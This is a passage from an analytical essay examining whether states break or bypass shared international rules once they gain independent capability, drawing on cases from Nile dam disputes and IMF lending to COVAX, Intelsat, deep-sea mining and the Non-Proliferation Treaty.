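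Egypt and Sudan still rely on the older agreements. allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026) reports that they did so again after their ministers met in Cairo in November 2026. But a treaty between two countries to divide a river can't bind a third. Ethiopia is a non-joiner, like Belmar in the herring story, because it never agreed to the 1959 shares. Egypt and Sudan are also non-joiners, because they haven't joined the upstream countries' agreement.

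The 1902 treaty gives Egypt and Sudan a better argument, but a dam that fills over several years and then lets the river through doesn't obviously "arrest" it. Customary law also binds states, even without their signature. *Notification and Consultation of Projects in Transboundary Water Resources*, a law-journal article, discusses whether Ethiopia had to consult Egypt before starting. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess a project in advance if it may do significant harm across a border. In 2013, two years into construction, an international panel with members from all three countries reported that Ethiopia's studies of the downstream effects needed more work. Ethiopia's conduct looks weakest on this point, though inadequate assessments are common among states with and without money.

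The 2015 Declaration of Principles is the only text about this dam that all three governments have signed. It requires them to avoid significant harm, use the water equitably and exchange data. It also says they will use joint studies to agree on rules for the first filling and yearly operation within 15 months of starting the studies. They were to agree on the filling rules "in parallel with" construction, and the dam's owner may adjust the operating rules from time to time. Outside mediation of a dispute requires the consent of all three governments.

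The joint studies stalled, and in July 2020 Ethiopia began filling the reservoir without agreed rules. Egypt regards this as a breach, because an obligation to agree on filling rules means little if one party can fill first. Ethiopia told DW that it has kept to the Declaration and shared data with its neighbours. Both readings are possible. The Declaration doesn't explicitly require Ethiopia to wait, or specify what happens if the parties try to agree and fail. But Ethiopia did promise to work towards agreed rules, and by filling the reservoir it removed most of its reason to make concessions.

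On balance, financing the dam independently was a mild bypass of the World Bank's rule, which applies only to projects the Bank pays for. Disregarding the 1959 water shares was a case of not joining a shared rule, and filling the reservoir was at most a disputed breach of a vague promise.

### Did the money change Ethiopia's behaviour?

Ethiopia had long wanted a dam there. The US Bureau of Reclamation identified the site in a survey from 1956 to 1964, but a coup in 1974, a war with Somalia and a long civil war then delayed the project. The government surveyed the site again in 2009 and 2010 and had a design by November 2010. The Egyptian revolution of early 2011 may have made it easier to announce the dam that March, but it can't explain the planning, which had begun earlier.

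Ethiopia's dam fits the claim in one respect, because the country's ability to build changed more than its wish to. But the government wanted to build before it had the money, and it set out to raise funds that came with no outside conditions. *Hydropower, Resilience, and Infrastructural Diplomacy in the Nile Basin* (Ezugwu, Apokhume and Chidozie) interprets the dam as a deliberate move away from dependence on aid, and as something Ethiopia can bargain with. If that interpretation is right, the wish to act alone led to the independent money as much as the reverse.

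Ethiopia also had its own money before it signed the Declaration in 2015, when it was four years into building a dam that it could pay for itself. It was already independent when it agreed to this text, which had few firm obligations, so its later conduct doesn't show a dependent member changing its behaviour once it became independent.

Domestic finance mattered most during the negotiations. Asharq Al-Awsat, in *ما الذي تريده القاهرة من واشنطن في نزاع «سد النهضة» وملف غزة؟*, quotes an Egyptian spokesman as saying that Egypt and Sudan went to Washington in February 2020 to sign a deal the United States had helped negotiate, and that Ethiopia didn't come. That September, the United States suspended some of its aid to Ethiopia. Ethiopia kept building because the aid wasn't paying for the dam. If the money for the dam had come from a lender in which the United States had the most votes, a threat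 to withhold it would have been much more serious.

A government can have the money to ignore its neighbours on one project and still depend on foreign lenders for nearly everything else. Ethiopia defaulted on its foreign bond in December 2023, and the IMF approved a $3.4 billion loan to the country in July 2024.

Talks over the dam have been frozen since 2024, and in October 2026 Egypt and Ethiopia expelled each other's diplomats. Two months earlier, an adviser to President Trump had offered to restart mediation, according to allAfrica's *U.S. Signals Readiness to Resume GERD Mediation As Nile Dispute Persists* (2026). Ethiopia's prime minister has said he is ready to negotiate. Egypt's foreign ministry replied, in El Balad's *الخارجية تحذر إثيوبيا*, that the parties had been talking for about 13 years and that a deal had once been ready to sign. Egypt still wants a binding agreement on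 how Ethiopia runs the dam.

The neighbours have other things to offer Ethiopia, which has no coast and badly wants access to the sea. Egypt's foreign minister says that Somalia tried to mediate, and allAfrica's *Egypt Reveals Somalia's Failed Mediation Effort in Dispute With Ethiopia* reports that the proposal included commercial access to a port south of Mogadishu. Egypt says that Ethiopia rejected the proposal. Egypt also says that the port and the dam are separate matters, which makes it harder to trade one for the other.

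### Turkey and the Ilısu dam

Turkey's Ilısu dam, on the Tigris upstream of Syria and Iraq, offers a comparison because Turkey began with foreign backing and lost it. In 2007 the export-credit agencies of Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which are public bodies that take on some of their exporters' risk, agreed to insure their countries' firms against losses on the project. They attached 153 conditions on resettlement, the environment, ancient monuments and the downstream countries. In December 2008 they gave Turkey 180 days to catch up on these conditions, and in July 2009 they withdrew because it had not done so.

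Turkish banks then lent the money, and construction continued. The reservoir drowned most of the old town of Hasankeyf, and the first turbine started in 2020. The agencies lost what influence they had over resettlement and the monuments when they left.

Turkey fell short of the conditions while it still had European backing, and turned to its own banks only afterwards. Perhaps Turkish officials already expected the banks to step in, which would have made the Europeans' threat less frightening. But they may also have lacked the time or the will to meet 153 conditions, and it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

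Turkey had promised Iraq in 1946 to keep it informed about works on the two rivers, but the two countries had no agreement on how to share the Tigris. Even so, after Turkey began to fill the reservoir in June 2018, it paused when Iraq complained of a water shortage and left most of the filling until the following year. By then Turkey needed no foreign lender's approval, so the pause must have had to do with its wider relations with Iraq. Turkey and Ethiopia both completed their dams without the outside money, which is good evidence that domestic finance weakens lenders' conditions. It is weaker evidence about promises to neighbours, because neither country had promised them much.

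### Borrowers with another lender

A poor country seldom has a state bank that can pay for everything, but it may have a second foreign lender. The World Bank and the IMF attach conditions to many of their loans, such as cutting a budget deficit or publishing the accounts of a state oil company. China's lenders have usually asked for few policy changes, though they often protect themselves by taking oil as security or requiring that Chinese firms do the work.

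Angola is the best-known case. When its civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank offered help with reconstruction if the government opened its markets, became more transparent and stopped pledging oil for short-term loans. China offered a $2 billion loan backed by oil and repayable over 17 years. Angola took the loan and declined the IMF and World Bank's offer. It broke no promise, since it had never accepted their conditions. Its independence depended on the oil price. After the price collapsed in 2008, Angola borrowed from the IMF, and again in 2018.

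A lender that fears losing a borrower may offer easier terms to keep it. Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, tested this on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013. He compared the average number of conditions on each country's World Bank projects in a given year with how much aid China and other donors had promised the country the year before. He accounted for the country's debt, income, growth and voting at the UN, and for differences between countries and between years.

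Chinese aid was associated with fewer loan conditions. In the 2015 working-paper version of Hernandez's article, a one-log-point rise in Chinese aid (multiplying it by about 2.7) was followed by 16 per cent fewer conditions, or about three fewer on a loan with 20. The published article's abstract gives 15 per cent fewer for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Taken literally, that would be an enormous effect, and the log-point version fits his method better. Aid from the large Western donors and Japan didn't reduce conditions. Where it made any difference, such as with British and French aid after 2000, it was associated with more conditions.

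There are several reasons to be cautious about Hernandez's finding. When he looked at Chinese aid alone and kept only the statistically significant control variables, the effect was no longer significant. He had expected middle-income countries to gain most because they have more bargaining power, but the effect of Chinese aid appeared only among low-income countries. The figures for Chinese aid begin in 2000 and come from media reports. Simply counting loan conditions also gives publishing a report the same weight as selling a national airline.

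Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, studied borrowers worldwide between 2005 and 2018 and found that Chinese aid had no significant effect on loan conditions. But countries whose UN votes were furthest from those of the United States received about 30 per cent more conditions than those whose votes were closest. Bank officials told Clark and Dolan in interviews that after 2012 the Bank had decided to reduce the usual number of conditions per loan from 10 or 11 to 7 or 8. This policy therefore accounts for part of the decline in conditions during the years when Chinese lending grew.

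The two studies differ in region, period and the kinds of condition they count, so they don't directly contradict each other. McLean suggests in *Negotiating over Transparency* that the results are also mixed because a Chinese loan helps a borrower bargain only if the Bank believes the borrower could get more Chinese loans. She finds that countries that both receive more Chinese aid and share China's foreign-policy positions accept fewer conditions. The difference appears in politically sensitive conditions, such as those on courts and government transparency, which an authoritarian government has most reason to resist.

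McLean also cites earlier research on what happened when borrowers lost an outside option. During the Cold War, governments that disliked Western conditions could turn to Moscow. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western donors asked for more political reform and enforced their conditions better. Borrowers' bargaining power therefore seems to have fallen when they lost an alternative, as well as risen when they gained one, although the donors' aims had also changed because they no longer needed allies against the Soviets.

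Easier terms of this kind are renegotiation, because the borrower stays and the Bank still lends. An alternative lender may also be unable to replace everything the old creditors can offer. In 2008 the Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a $9.2 billion deal with a group of Chinese companies, worth at least 90 per cent of the country's annual output. If it had signed, it would have lost a large write-off of its old debts, which only the old creditors could grant. By Hernandez's account, the government cut the loan to $3 billion and dropped the mines it had offered as security.

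### Paying off the IMF

Brazil and Argentina went further in December 2005, announcing within days of each other that they would repay everything they owed the IMF ahead of schedule, about $15.5 billion for Brazil and $9.8 billion for Argentina. High export earnings had given both countries large foreign currency reserves. Argentina's president, Néstor Kirchner, presented the payment as an escape from the IMF's influence.

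Repaying a loan early breaks no rule, and both countries remained members. The conditions on their loans ended with the loans. But every member of the Fund, whether or not it borrows, has duties, including submitting to regular reviews of its economy and providing accurate statistics. Brazil continued its reviews, and in 2009 it offered to lend the Fund $10 billion. Argentina, by contrast, had no review between 2006 and 2016. In 2007 its government took control of the statistics office, which then published inflation figures that few economists believed. The Fund censured Argentina over its data in February 2013.

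Argentina fits the claim better than the dams do. It had obligations as a member of the Fund, built up its own reserves, stopped needing the Fund's loans, and then broke the rules. While it was borrowing, it could hardly have refused a review, because the Fund could have stopped the loan. But Brazil also had its own reserves at the time and kept to the rules, so reserves alone can't explain what Argentina did. The Argentine government also had a domestic reason to understate inflation, because the interest it owed on bonds rose with the official index.

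Mauricio Macri won the presidency in late 2015. His government repaired the statistics and invited the Fund back, and the Fund lifted the censure in November 2016. Argentina didn't borrow from the Fund again until 2018, when it took the largest loan in the Fund's history. Having its own money had made the breach possible, but a change of government was enough to end it before Argentina depended on the Fund again.

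### Buying vaccines together and separately

In spring 2020 nobody knew which Covid-19 vaccines would work, so a country that ordered just one might end up with nothing. COVAX was a scheme to pool that risk by ordering many vaccines for many countries and sharing out whichever succeeded. It was run mainly by the World Health Organization, Gavi (which buys vaccines for poor countries) and CEPI (which funds vaccine development). It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

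Countries joined COVAX on one of two tracks. Richer countries paid for their own doses and could order enough for 10 to 50 per cent of their people. They could commit to buying whatever COVAX obtained, with a down payment of $1.60 a dose, or pay $3.10 a dose in advance and keep the right to refuse a particular vaccine. Donors paid for doses for 92 poorer economies. COVAX planned to offer every participant enough for 20 per cent of its population before anyone received more.

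Wealthy governments made their own vaccine deals before COVAX asked its self-financing members for firm commitments in September 2020. Britain and the United States each reached an agreement with AstraZeneca that May, and the EU and others soon followed. By the end of the year, Canada had reserved enough doses to vaccinate its population several times over.

These contracts could delay COVAX without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose a factory makes 50 million doses a month, and governments have already ordered 300 million. The next buyer waits six months for its first dose. COVAX was often that buyer, because it had to raise money before it could sign. It reached an agreement with Pfizer in January 2021, six months after the United States did. It made its first delivery to a country on the donor-funded track, Ghana, in late February, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating people.

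By the end of 2021, COVAX had shipped fewer than half of its two billion doses. At that point, 8.5 per cent of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with 76 to 78 per cent in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. Some poor countries also lacked refrigerators and health workers, and donated doses sometimes arrived shortly before they expired.

Rich members had bypassed COVAX while belonging to it, but they had been rich all along and had never relied on it for most of their vaccines, so newly gained independence doesn't explain their behavior. The United States refused to join under Donald Trump and joined in early 2021 under Joe Biden, although it was equally wealthy under both presidents.

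Poorer COVAX members also looked elsewhere. In March 2021 the African Union arranged to buy 220 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for its member states, many of which were on COVAX's donor-funded track. They had much less money than Canada, but they too could see that COVAX would be late. Many governments, rich and poor, wanted to make their own arrangements, but richer ones could make better arrangements sooner.

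Defenders of the rich members reply that these countries used COVAX as insurance, as its organisers had invited them to do. Gavi told governments with their own vaccine contracts that COVAX would protect them if those vaccines failed. This is a good answer to the charge of defection, because nobody had promised to buy only through COVAX, and the rich members' payments helped fund its early orders. Canada drew criticism for accepting COVAX doses in early 2021, but it had paid for them and was entitled to them.

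The reply is less persuasive about the delays. Insurance deals with the risk that a vaccine fails, but several vaccines succeeded, and the problem became a shortage of doses. A rich country that had made three deals as insurance then had three places in the queue. COVAX could have required its members to give up separate contracts, but many of the richest would probably have stayed out, as the United States did even without such a rule. COVAX attracted most of the world's governments by asking them to give up very little, which fits Downs and colleagues' account of shallow agreements well.

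A shortage of money added to COVAX's problems. By the end of 2020 donors had provided about $2.4 billion for the 92 poorer economies, while the American government had committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying vaccines, mostly for its own people. The shortage and the bilateral contracts are largely the same explanation, because the governments that could have paid COVAX earlier were buying for themselves. Early money would have moved COVAX up the queue for vaccines without adding factories.

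Export limits also disrupted COVAX, which had counted on AstraZeneca doses from the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. In March 2021, as infections in India rose steeply, the Indian government held back most exports, and deliveries to COVAX didn't resume until November. India was one of the 92 economies whose doses donors were to pay for, but it could keep the vaccines because the factory was on its territory. A richer country without a vaccine factory couldn't have done this.

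## Independent technology: satellites, seabed mining and nuclear weapons

Like India with its vaccine factory, a country with its own rockets, mining ships or uranium plants has an advantage that other governments can't take away by refusing a loan. Governments tried to write shared rules for satellites, seabed mining and nuclear weapons while some of them were learning to act alone.

### The satellite system that its members owned

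In the early 1960s only the United States and the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit. In 1961 President Kennedy offered to lead a satellite system open to every country, as Rein and Frank recount in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*. In 1964 a group of mostly Western governments founded Intelsat, which owned the satellites that carried telephone calls and television between continents. The system achieved global coverage in 1969, in time for 500 million people to watch the first moon landing, according to *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

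Intelsat's permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), tied ownership to use. Each government named a "signatory", usually the state telephone monopoly, to invest on its behalf. The United States named a private company, Comsat. A signatory that accounted for 10 per cent of the traffic owned 10 per cent of Intelsat and paid 10 per cent of its capital costs. Every user paid the same rate for the same type of service, which helped countries with little traffic.

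Votes on the Board of Governors also depended on use, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of them. If one of 20 governors had a 52 per cent share, the treaty divided the extra 12 points equally among the other 19. Most important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, so a governor with 40 per cent could keep the others from reaching that total. But a proposal also passed if all but three governors supported it, whatever their shares, so the largest member needed three allies to block a decision. This was a considerable concession from the United States, because Comsat had owned 61 per cent of the original consortium.

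The treaty's preamble stated the goal of "a single global commercial telecommunications satellite system", but the treaty let members launch their own satellites if they consulted first.

| Purpose of the separate satellites | Whom the member consulted | What they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic telephone and television | Board of Governors | Interference with Intelsat's signals |
| International telephone and television | Assembly of Parties, one vote per country | Interference, "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, and effects on direct links between members |
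| Specialised services, such as weather or navigation | Assembly of Parties | Interference |
| National security | Nobody | Nothing |

Intelsat had to answer within six months, and its answer was only a recommendation. A member that asked, heard objections and launched anyway had arguably kept the rule, though others could say it had gone against the preamble. As with the World Bank's rule on shared rivers, an objection could delay and embarrass the member but couldn't block the project. A member could also leave easily, by giving three months' notice and paying its share of spending that Intelsat had already approved.

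### How the capable members used their freedom

Western Europe comes closest to showing that states abandon shared rules once they can act alone. In the early 1970s France and West Germany built an experimental communications satellite called Symphonie but had no working rocket to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it only if they didn't use it commercially, which protected Intelsat. European governments then developed the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979 and let them launch commercial satellites without relying on the United States. In 1983 it launched the first satellite for Eutelsat, a regional organisation whose members also belonged to Intelsat.

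But they didn't leave Intelsat, and the treaty had allowed for systems like theirs, so this was a mild form of bypass. Arab governments also set up a regional system, Arabsat. GAO found in 1996 that many of Intelsat's regional competitors belonged to governments or telephone monopolies that were also Intelsat signatories. These owners had money in both systems, which gave them a reason to compete with Intelsat without ruining it. The Soviet Union did not belong to Intelsat when it founded a separate organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, so this was a case of non-joining.

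The United States could build and launch satellites before Intelsat existed, but it protected Intelsat's position for twenty years. According to a later GAO summary, that changed in 1984, when President Reagan decided that more competition would serve the national interest. New technology doesn't explain that timing well. American policy had turned against telephone monopolies in general, and the break-up of AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, took effect the same year.

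Even then, the government limited what its own companies could do. It initially barred them from carrying calls that connected to public telephone networks, which were Intelsat's main business. Intelsat then repeatedly found that it could withstand more competition, and each time the United States loosened the limits. In 1996 the United States planned to remove the last limits by January 1997. The rule on economic harm thus restrained Intelsat's strongest member for more than a decade, although the only penalty for breaking it was possible expulsion.

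The treaty required consultation about separate satellites but not about seabed cables, which did much of the damage that the rule was supposed to prevent. Fibre-optic cables served 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996, and they carried telephone calls without the echo and delay that satellites cause. A regime written around one technology can become less effective when members adopt another, even if nobody intends to escape it.

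### Selling Intelsat

PanAmSat, the first private company to try to build a rival global system, began launching satellites in 1988. It and other companies complained that Intelsat paid little tax, had immunity from lawsuits and belonged to telephone monopolies that often decided who could enter their national markets. Intelsat's own managers thought decisions among so many governments took too long. According to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company.

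Congress added pressure in March 2000 with the ORBIT Act, which made Intelsat's licences to serve the American market depend on full privatisation. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a private company, and its signatories received shares in it. The American government's influence over how Intelsat changed came from the threat to restrict access to American customers rather than from its ability to launch satellites without Intelsat, which it had all along.

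In 1996 a State Department official told GAO that virtually all the other members wanted to keep some intergovernmental body to guarantee basic services, and they did keep one, called ITSO. It supervises the company's promises to maintain global coverage and serve countries that depend on its satellites. According to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026), it also has the task of protecting the members' rights to orbital positions and frequencies if the company gives them up, misuses them or goes bankrupt.

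So the capable members first built alternatives and then changed Intelsat from within. Membership meanwhile grew from 114 countries when Rein and Frank wrote in the 1980s to 149 by 2013, which is some evidence against a collapse. But ITSO's members now share much less than Intelsat's did, because they supervise a company instead of owning a satellite system together.

### The International Seabed Authority

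Polymetallic nodules cover parts of the deep Pacific floor. These lumps are about the size of a potato and contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The richest known field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, lies between Hawaii and Mexico, outside any country's waters.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) calls this part of the seabed the common heritage of mankind and puts its minerals under the International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members. A company can apply for a contract only if a member state sponsors it and takes responsibility for supervising it. A company from a rich country normally has to offer two sites of similar value, and the Authority reserves one for developing countries. The Authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts, but these don't permit commercial mining, and it hasn't finished the rules under which it could allow that.

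The United States helped write the Convention and then refused to sign it. President Reagan objected to the seabed rules, including one that would have required companies to share their mining technology. Staying out won the United States better terms in 1994, when other governments rewrote those rules, largely to satisfy it and its allies. President Clinton signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention, so the United States still hasn't joined.

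Congress had already passed its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. It lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, license Americans to explore and mine in international waters. The United States holds that mining there is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. NOAA issued rules for exploration in 1981 and for commercial mining in 1989.

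The United States stayed out of the Convention mainly because of opposition in the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority. Technology doesn't explain the decision. In 1984 the United States reached an understanding with Belgium, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands to avoid licensing the same sites. These were also rich countries with an interest in mining the seabed, and several had similar laws, but all seven joined the Convention in the 1990s.

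### The American licensing route since 2025

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has spent more than a decade preparing to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Two of its subsidiaries have exploration contracts from the Authority, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. In 2021 Nauru used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, but the Authority missed the deadline.

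On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to speed up licences under the 1980 law. Five days later an American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied for a permit to mine. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) describes the switch to a US permit as a way around stalled talks at the Authority. The company had already tested its equipment in the Pacific in 2022, so its outside option came from a government willing to license it rather than from a sudden improvement in its technology.

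NOAA introduced a combined procedure for exploration licences and mining permits in January 2026, and the company applied again. Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026) gives the area as about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in the first application. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports that NOAA later found the application fully compliant. This finding meant that the paperwork met the law's requirements, but the company still needed an environmental review and a final decision before it could start.

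In early November 2026, The Metals Company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., had passed an early stage of the same process in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

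Later in November the US government awarded its first leases for deep-sea mineral exploration, but these cover a different part of the seabed. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a private company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres of federal waters. The United States controls the minerals there under rules that nearly every government accepts, so the leases don't bypass the Authority.

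### Who has broken a seabed rule?

China's foreign ministry said in April 2025 that the American order violated international law. The European Commission said it regretted the order, and the Authority's secretary-general insisted that no state may exploit the international seabed outside the Convention. Their best legal argument is that the common-heritage principle has become customary law, which binds even states that never signed. The United States replies that it has objected since the early 1980s, and custom doesn't normally bind a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Critics also point to Clinton's signature, since a state that has signed an agreement is supposed not to undermine it before deciding whether to ratify. But the United States had refused these rules for four decades before it acted on that refusal in 2025, so neither argument makes it a member that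 has defected.

The company and its partners are in a different position, because several of them did accept obligations.

| Party | Its obligation to the Authority | Its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Never ratified the Convention | Non-joining |
| The Metals Company | Holds exploration contracts through two subsidiaries | Bypass through a third subsidiary; breach is disputed |
| Nauru and Tonga | Members that must supervise the subsidiaries they sponsor | Still sponsors; breach is disputed |
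| Members whose firms might ship or refine the nodules | Must not recognise rights to minerals taken outside the Authority's system | Depends on what they allow |

The company can argue that its American subsidiary is a separate legal person with no contract to break. That defence is weakened by the fact that the first area the subsidiary asked NOAA for permission to mine overlapped with the area that the Authority had assigned to the company's Nauruan subsidiary. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked its legal and technical commission to examine whether contractors were honouring their contracts. Nauru and Tonga revised their agreements with the company that year instead of ending them. Both are small states with few other sources of income, and neither has a mining industry that could work without the company. If they did break their duties as sponsors, their dependence on the company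 would explain it better than an ability to act alone.

The last row of the table may matter most in practice, because a mining ship needs crews, ports and a refinery, and many of the firms that could supply them come from countries that belong to the Authority. If those governments enforce the Convention, an American permit will be worth less than it appears. The United States could build its own refineries, but that would take years. More than 35 governments had called for a ban or pause on seabed mining by mid-2025, but those calls don't show how the governments would treat a shipment of nickel mined under an American permit.

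### The ability to build a bomb

The state most capable of seabed mining stayed outside the treaty that governs it, whereas almost every state capable of building nuclear weapons has promised by treaty not to build them.

The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is usually obtaining the explosive material. A country can enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, or run a reactor and chemically separate plutonium from the spent fuel. The same plants can make fuel for power stations. Latent capability, or latency, means being able to build a weapon without having done so. It is a matter of degree, since a country with a laboratory that separates a few grams of plutonium is much further from a bomb than one with a factory that enriches uranium by the tonne.

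Uranium gets easier to enrich as the process goes on. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 60 per cent, a plant has to remove all but about five of the other 993. To reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons, it has to remove only about four more. A country with a large stock of 60 per cent uranium has therefore done nearly all the work needed to enrich it to 90 per cent.

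The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-armed the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire one and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for several proposals for AI. In return they may develop civil nuclear power. A member can leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice and explain those events to the other members and the UN Security Council.

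In *Almost Nuclear* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach counted the countries that operated a plant of any size for enriching uranium or separating plutonium between 1939 and 2012. They found 31, and ten of them, about a third, built weapons. Most of those ten had not promised to abstain, so that share is a poor measure of how well the treaty worked.

| Countries that built weapons | Position under the NPT |
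|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China | The treaty recognises them as nuclear-armed |
| Israel, India, Pakistan | Never joined |
| South Africa | Built weapons before joining, dismantled them and joined in 1991 |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006 |

Only North Korea joined as a country without nuclear weapons and then built them. The other 21 capable countries haven't built any, and none has left the treaty. Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so by that measure Japan could make over a thousand. (Most of this material comes from power reactors and is harder to use in weapons.)

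### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT at the urging of the Soviet Union, which had offered to supply power reactors. Within about a year it was running a small reactor at Yongbyon. The reactor used natural uranium, which North Korea could mine, so no foreign supplier could stop it by withholding fuel. North Korea didn't accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors' samples then suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and the IAEA demanded access to two sites where waste might show whether it had. In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

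North Korea suspended its 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it took effect. It then renegotiated: in a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. The other members have never agreed on whether this withdrawal was valid.

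North Korea is the clearest case for the claim in the three fields. It accepted a demanding rule, acquired a domestic source of plutonium, broke the rule and then left the treaty. However, it had also lost most of the benefits of membership. The Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990, soon ended its subsidised trade with the North and never delivered the reactors it had promised. In the terms of the herring example, North Korea's payoff from complying had fallen and its payoff from going alone had risen. It also feared an American attack, particularly after President Bush grouped it with Iraq and Iran in 2002. Japan and Germany, which had better technology, faced neither of these problems.

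The IAEA's board has formally found six members in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In most of these cases, the government hid its work while it was still trying to master the technology. It wanted a weapon before it had the means to build one, much as Ethiopia wanted a dam before it had the money.

### Capability and motive

Statistical studies link both capability and motive to the pursuit of nuclear weapons. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that moves towards nuclear weapons were associated with a country's level of economic development, the threats it faced, the lack of a great-power protector and low integration in the world economy. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke studied starting a weapons programme separately from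 possessing a weapon, and found that technology and security fears were both associated with starting a programme. Fuhrmann found in 2009 that foreign help with civil nuclear power also made a weapons programme more likely, especially in countries that faced security threats.

These findings support a modest version of the claim, that capability raises the risk of a state abandoning shared rules. They also imply that capability seldom leads to nuclear weapons without a serious threat, which fits the 21 countries that stopped before building one. The samples contain very few weapons programmes, so the estimates depend heavily on how researchers classify a handful of cases.

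Jo and Gartzke also found that NPT members were less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. As with the Monetary Fund's rule on payments, this may be because countries with no interest in a bomb were more likely to sign. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that membership made countries less likely to pursue weapons. Their correction has the same limits as those in the payments studies.

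### Why capable states stayed

South Korea shows how several restraints can work together. In the early 1970s, worried by American troop withdrawals, it began a secret nuclear weapons programme and tried to buy a plutonium plant from France. The United States warned that going ahead would put the whole security relationship at risk, and France cancelled the sale in 1976, a year after South Korea joined the NPT. South Korea is now far more capable of building nuclear weapons, and polls regularly show that most South Koreans favour having them. It has used its ability to leave the treaty to bargain for better terms. After President Yoon said in January 2023 that the country might acquire nuclear weapons, the United States agreed to consult his government more closely about nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty.

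A South Korean bomb would replace part of what the alliance provides, but not American troops, intelligence or trade. This helps explain why nuclear technology has so rarely led countries to abandon shared rules. A country that can make a weapon still depends on others for much else, and they can withdraw those things if it breaks the rules. For example, the United States made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor in 1988 after a Taiwanese official defected with evidence of weapons work.

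Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way, but have deterred countries from starting one. American laws made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, and he found that only governments with little economic or military dependence on the United States have pursued nuclear weapons since then. The countries that are sanctioned are therefore the least likely to yield, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are. His argument supports the first step of the claim, that dependence keeps countries to the rules. But he measured dependence on the United States as a protector and trading partner, which a country doesn't end by learning to enrich uranium.

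Dependence on nuclear supplies has a more mixed effect on restraint. India tested a device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which came to refuse most sales to countries that didn't accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. A country that wants imported reactors and fuel therefore has a reason to follow the rules. But importing them also helps a country train engineers, as Fuhrmann's result suggests. And in 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their rule, so apparently a country with a large market can win an exception without ever joining the NPT.

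Inspections discourage cheating by exposing it sooner. They can't physically prevent it, and they can miss it. Before 1991, Iraq ran a large secret programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. Since 1997, many countries have accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The North Korean samples show that inspectors can catch cheating even with limited access, but also that catching it doesn't necessarily stop it.

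### Iran

Iran was still a member of the NPT in late November 2026, although it had broken its inspection agreement, according to the IAEA's board.

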